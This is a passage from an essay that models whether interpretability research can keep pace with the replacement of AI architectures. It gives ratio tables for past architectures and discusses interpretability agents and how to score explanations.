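u = (T − L) / T     or 0 if L is greater than T
```

| T, years in use | L, years to understand | u |
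|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75 per cent |

The value of u depends only on the ratio of L to T, so it stays the same if AI makes both architecture design and interpretability twice as fast. Fast replacement is a problem only if understanding does not speed up as well.

The model can include carry-over as r, the share of the work that researchers do not have to repeat. An architecture that would take L years to understand from scratch then takes (1 − r) · L years. With T = 2 and L = 4, researchers catch up only if r is above one half. If r is seven eighths, the remaining work takes half a year, which gives the last row of the table.

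We can also apply the formula to the history so far if we set a low bar and count the first partial circuit as understanding. The figures for transformers and Mamba run to December 2026 because both are still in use.

| Architecture | T, years | L, years | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image networks, 2012 to about 2021 | 9 | 8 | 11 per cent |
| LSTMs for text, 2013 to 2018 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Transformers, since 2017 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 53 per cent |
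| Mamba, since 2023 | 3 | 0.6 | 81 per cent |

By this measure the LSTM is the worst case, and L has fallen with each later architecture. If carry-over alone explained why Mamba took seven months and transformers took 54, r would be about 0.87. That estimate is too high, because Mamba also had more researchers ready to study it, and its first circuit consisted mostly of whole layers.

Under a stricter standard, where understanding means a full account of how a language model works, L is longer than T and u is zero in every row. The choice of standard therefore matters more than the speed of replacement, which is the main weakness of the original argument. The model also leaves out two opposing effects. People often keep using an old architecture after a new one appears, which gives researchers more time, but interest in the old one tends to collapse, which makes L longer.

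### Whether AI can shorten the time to understand

If AI agents can speed up the design of architectures, they might also help us understand them faster. Researchers have already built agents for interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how such an agent could check a model for hidden gender bias. It would train a probe to test whether the model's activations encode a person's gender, turn the probe into a steering direction, and check whether the model's answers depend on that direction. This covers levels 1 to 3 without human help, and an agent could repeat it for thousands of properties. But one study of such agents has so far found no clear benefit from giving them current tools for reading activations over just having them question the model and observe its answers.

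The lack of a clear score is probably the biggest obstacle. An agent that designs a layer can train a small model and learn within hours or days whether the change helped, but there is no equally simple way to check whether an agent's explanation of a circuit is right or complete. Better models alone won't remove this advantage for architecture search, and it is the best reason to worry that AI will shorten T more than L.

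Research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, shows how easily a careful explanation can be incomplete. In 2023, one team explained the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and combined them in a broader account. All three teams did rigorous work, and the networks were far simpler than a language model. An AI agent that produced the first explanation in an afternoon would have saved a lot of time, but someone would still have had to find the gaps in it.

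Explanations are easier to score if they have to make predictions. ARC's challenge to derive a small network's accuracy from its weights is one example, because researchers can check whether the estimate is as good as sampling. The open question of what controls unit 1150 in the English LSTM could be another, because an agent could not recall the answer from its training data. Researchers could ask an agent to work out the answer from the weights and predict the effects of changing some of them, then check the predictions. The time the agent needed to get them right would directly measure L, at least for one behaviour in one old network.
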